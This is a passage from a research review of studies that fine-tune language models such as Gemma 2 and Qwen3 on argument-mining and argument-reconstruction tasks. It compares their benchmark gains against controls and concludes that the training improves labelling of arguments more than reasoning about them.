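In *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on a wider range of tasks. They wrote instructions for 105 tasks from 30 published datasets, covering mining, assessment and generation, and kept 21 of them for testing. They trained the model on the rest, along with another 52,445 tasks generated with Llama 3 70B.

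After specialised training on argument tasks, a model's F1 on classification tasks it had not seen rose from 0.50 to 0.65. A control model with the same general instruction training, but more of it instead of the argument tasks, stayed at 0.50, so extra practice at following instructions does not explain the gain. The score on a benchmark of ordinary language tasks was 0.62 both before and after the specialised training, so the gain did not carry over to language tasks in general.

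Most of the gain came from the real datasets. Training on them alone raised the score to 0.63, while training on the invented tasks alone raised it to 0.52. When two of the researchers checked 200 invented tasks, they found a fully acceptable answer in only 62.5%. Google's instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 scored 0.62 without any special training in argument, so the full training gained three points over a model that anyone can download.

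The unseen classification tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. They involved judging stance and labelling relations in debates, essays and short arguments, so the rise to 0.65 is a rise in recognition. Some of the training tasks did require reasoning, but on one of these, judging whether an argument has a logical gap at a marked point, the model scored 0.50 on a balanced sample, no better than guessing. Stahl and colleagues therefore give good evidence that broad training improves the labelling of arguments, but hardly any that it improves reasoning about them.

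### Training on reconstruction

Ryu and colleagues trained small models on a task closer to reasoning, reconstructing arguments with their unstated premises, and then fine-tuned them on seven other tasks. The controls used the same number of training steps. One trained models on the argument texts alone, and another used free-form analyses written by a larger model.

The table shows results for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three of the tasks. The first and last columns give accuracy and the middle column gives macro F1, all as percentages.

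| Training before the target task | Choosing a warrant | Judging legal arguments | Logical reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 47.2 | 74.1 |
| Argument texts only | 88.3 | 48.6 | 78.3 |
| Free-form analysis | 90.2 | 51.7 | 74.3 |
| Reconstructions | 90.8 | 58.5 | 79.0 |

Training on reconstruction ranked first in every column, but in two of them a control produced most of the same gain. Training on the argument texts alone worked nearly as well for logical reasoning questions, and training on free-form analysis worked nearly as well for warrants. On rating argument quality, the texts alone scored 41.1 and reconstructions 41.0, so learning to reconstruct arguments added nothing there.

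Legal arguments are the exception, since reconstruction raised the score on them by 11 points, much more than either control did. Training on two older reconstruction datasets, one built from logical templates and the other from quiz questions, raised it by eight or nine points, so practice at spelling out inferences probably helped. However, the test has only 98 items, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 18 points. Ryu and colleagues tested significance only against no prior training, not against the controls.

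The larger Qwen3 model, with eight billion parameters, gained eight points on legal arguments but only about one on each of the other two tasks. It had less room to improve on those two because it already scored well on them without any preparation.

Reconstruction combines recognition with reasoning, because a model must find the stated premises and supply the missing ones. The gain on legal arguments could come from either. Training a third group only to label the stated claims and premises in the same texts would separate the two, but none of these studies did so.

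It also matters which arguments a model practises on. Ryu and colleagues found that adding fallacious arguments, about 9% of the training set, lowered later scores, so they left these arguments out of their main experiments. They suggest that scores fell because the later tests contain few fallacies. By contrast, *Reason from Fallacy* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on tasks about understanding logical fallacies significantly improved models' logical reasoning. The two kinds of practice differ, because a model that faithfully reconstructs a bad argument repeats its bad inference, whereas a model that has to understand a fallacy learns why the inference fails.

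Ryu and colleagues also gave reconstruction training to two models that had already learned to follow instructions, and tested them without any further training. On choosing warrants, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 70.0 to 74.3 and Qwen3 4B from 71.7 to 73.8. On the logical reasoning questions, Qwen2.5 rose from 69.4 to 73.1, but Qwen3 fell slightly, from 81.3 to 81.1. Qwen3 also fell from 65.4 to 61.8 on legal arguments. Practice at reconstruction seems to help most where a model is weak, and not to reliably improve one that already reasons fairly well.
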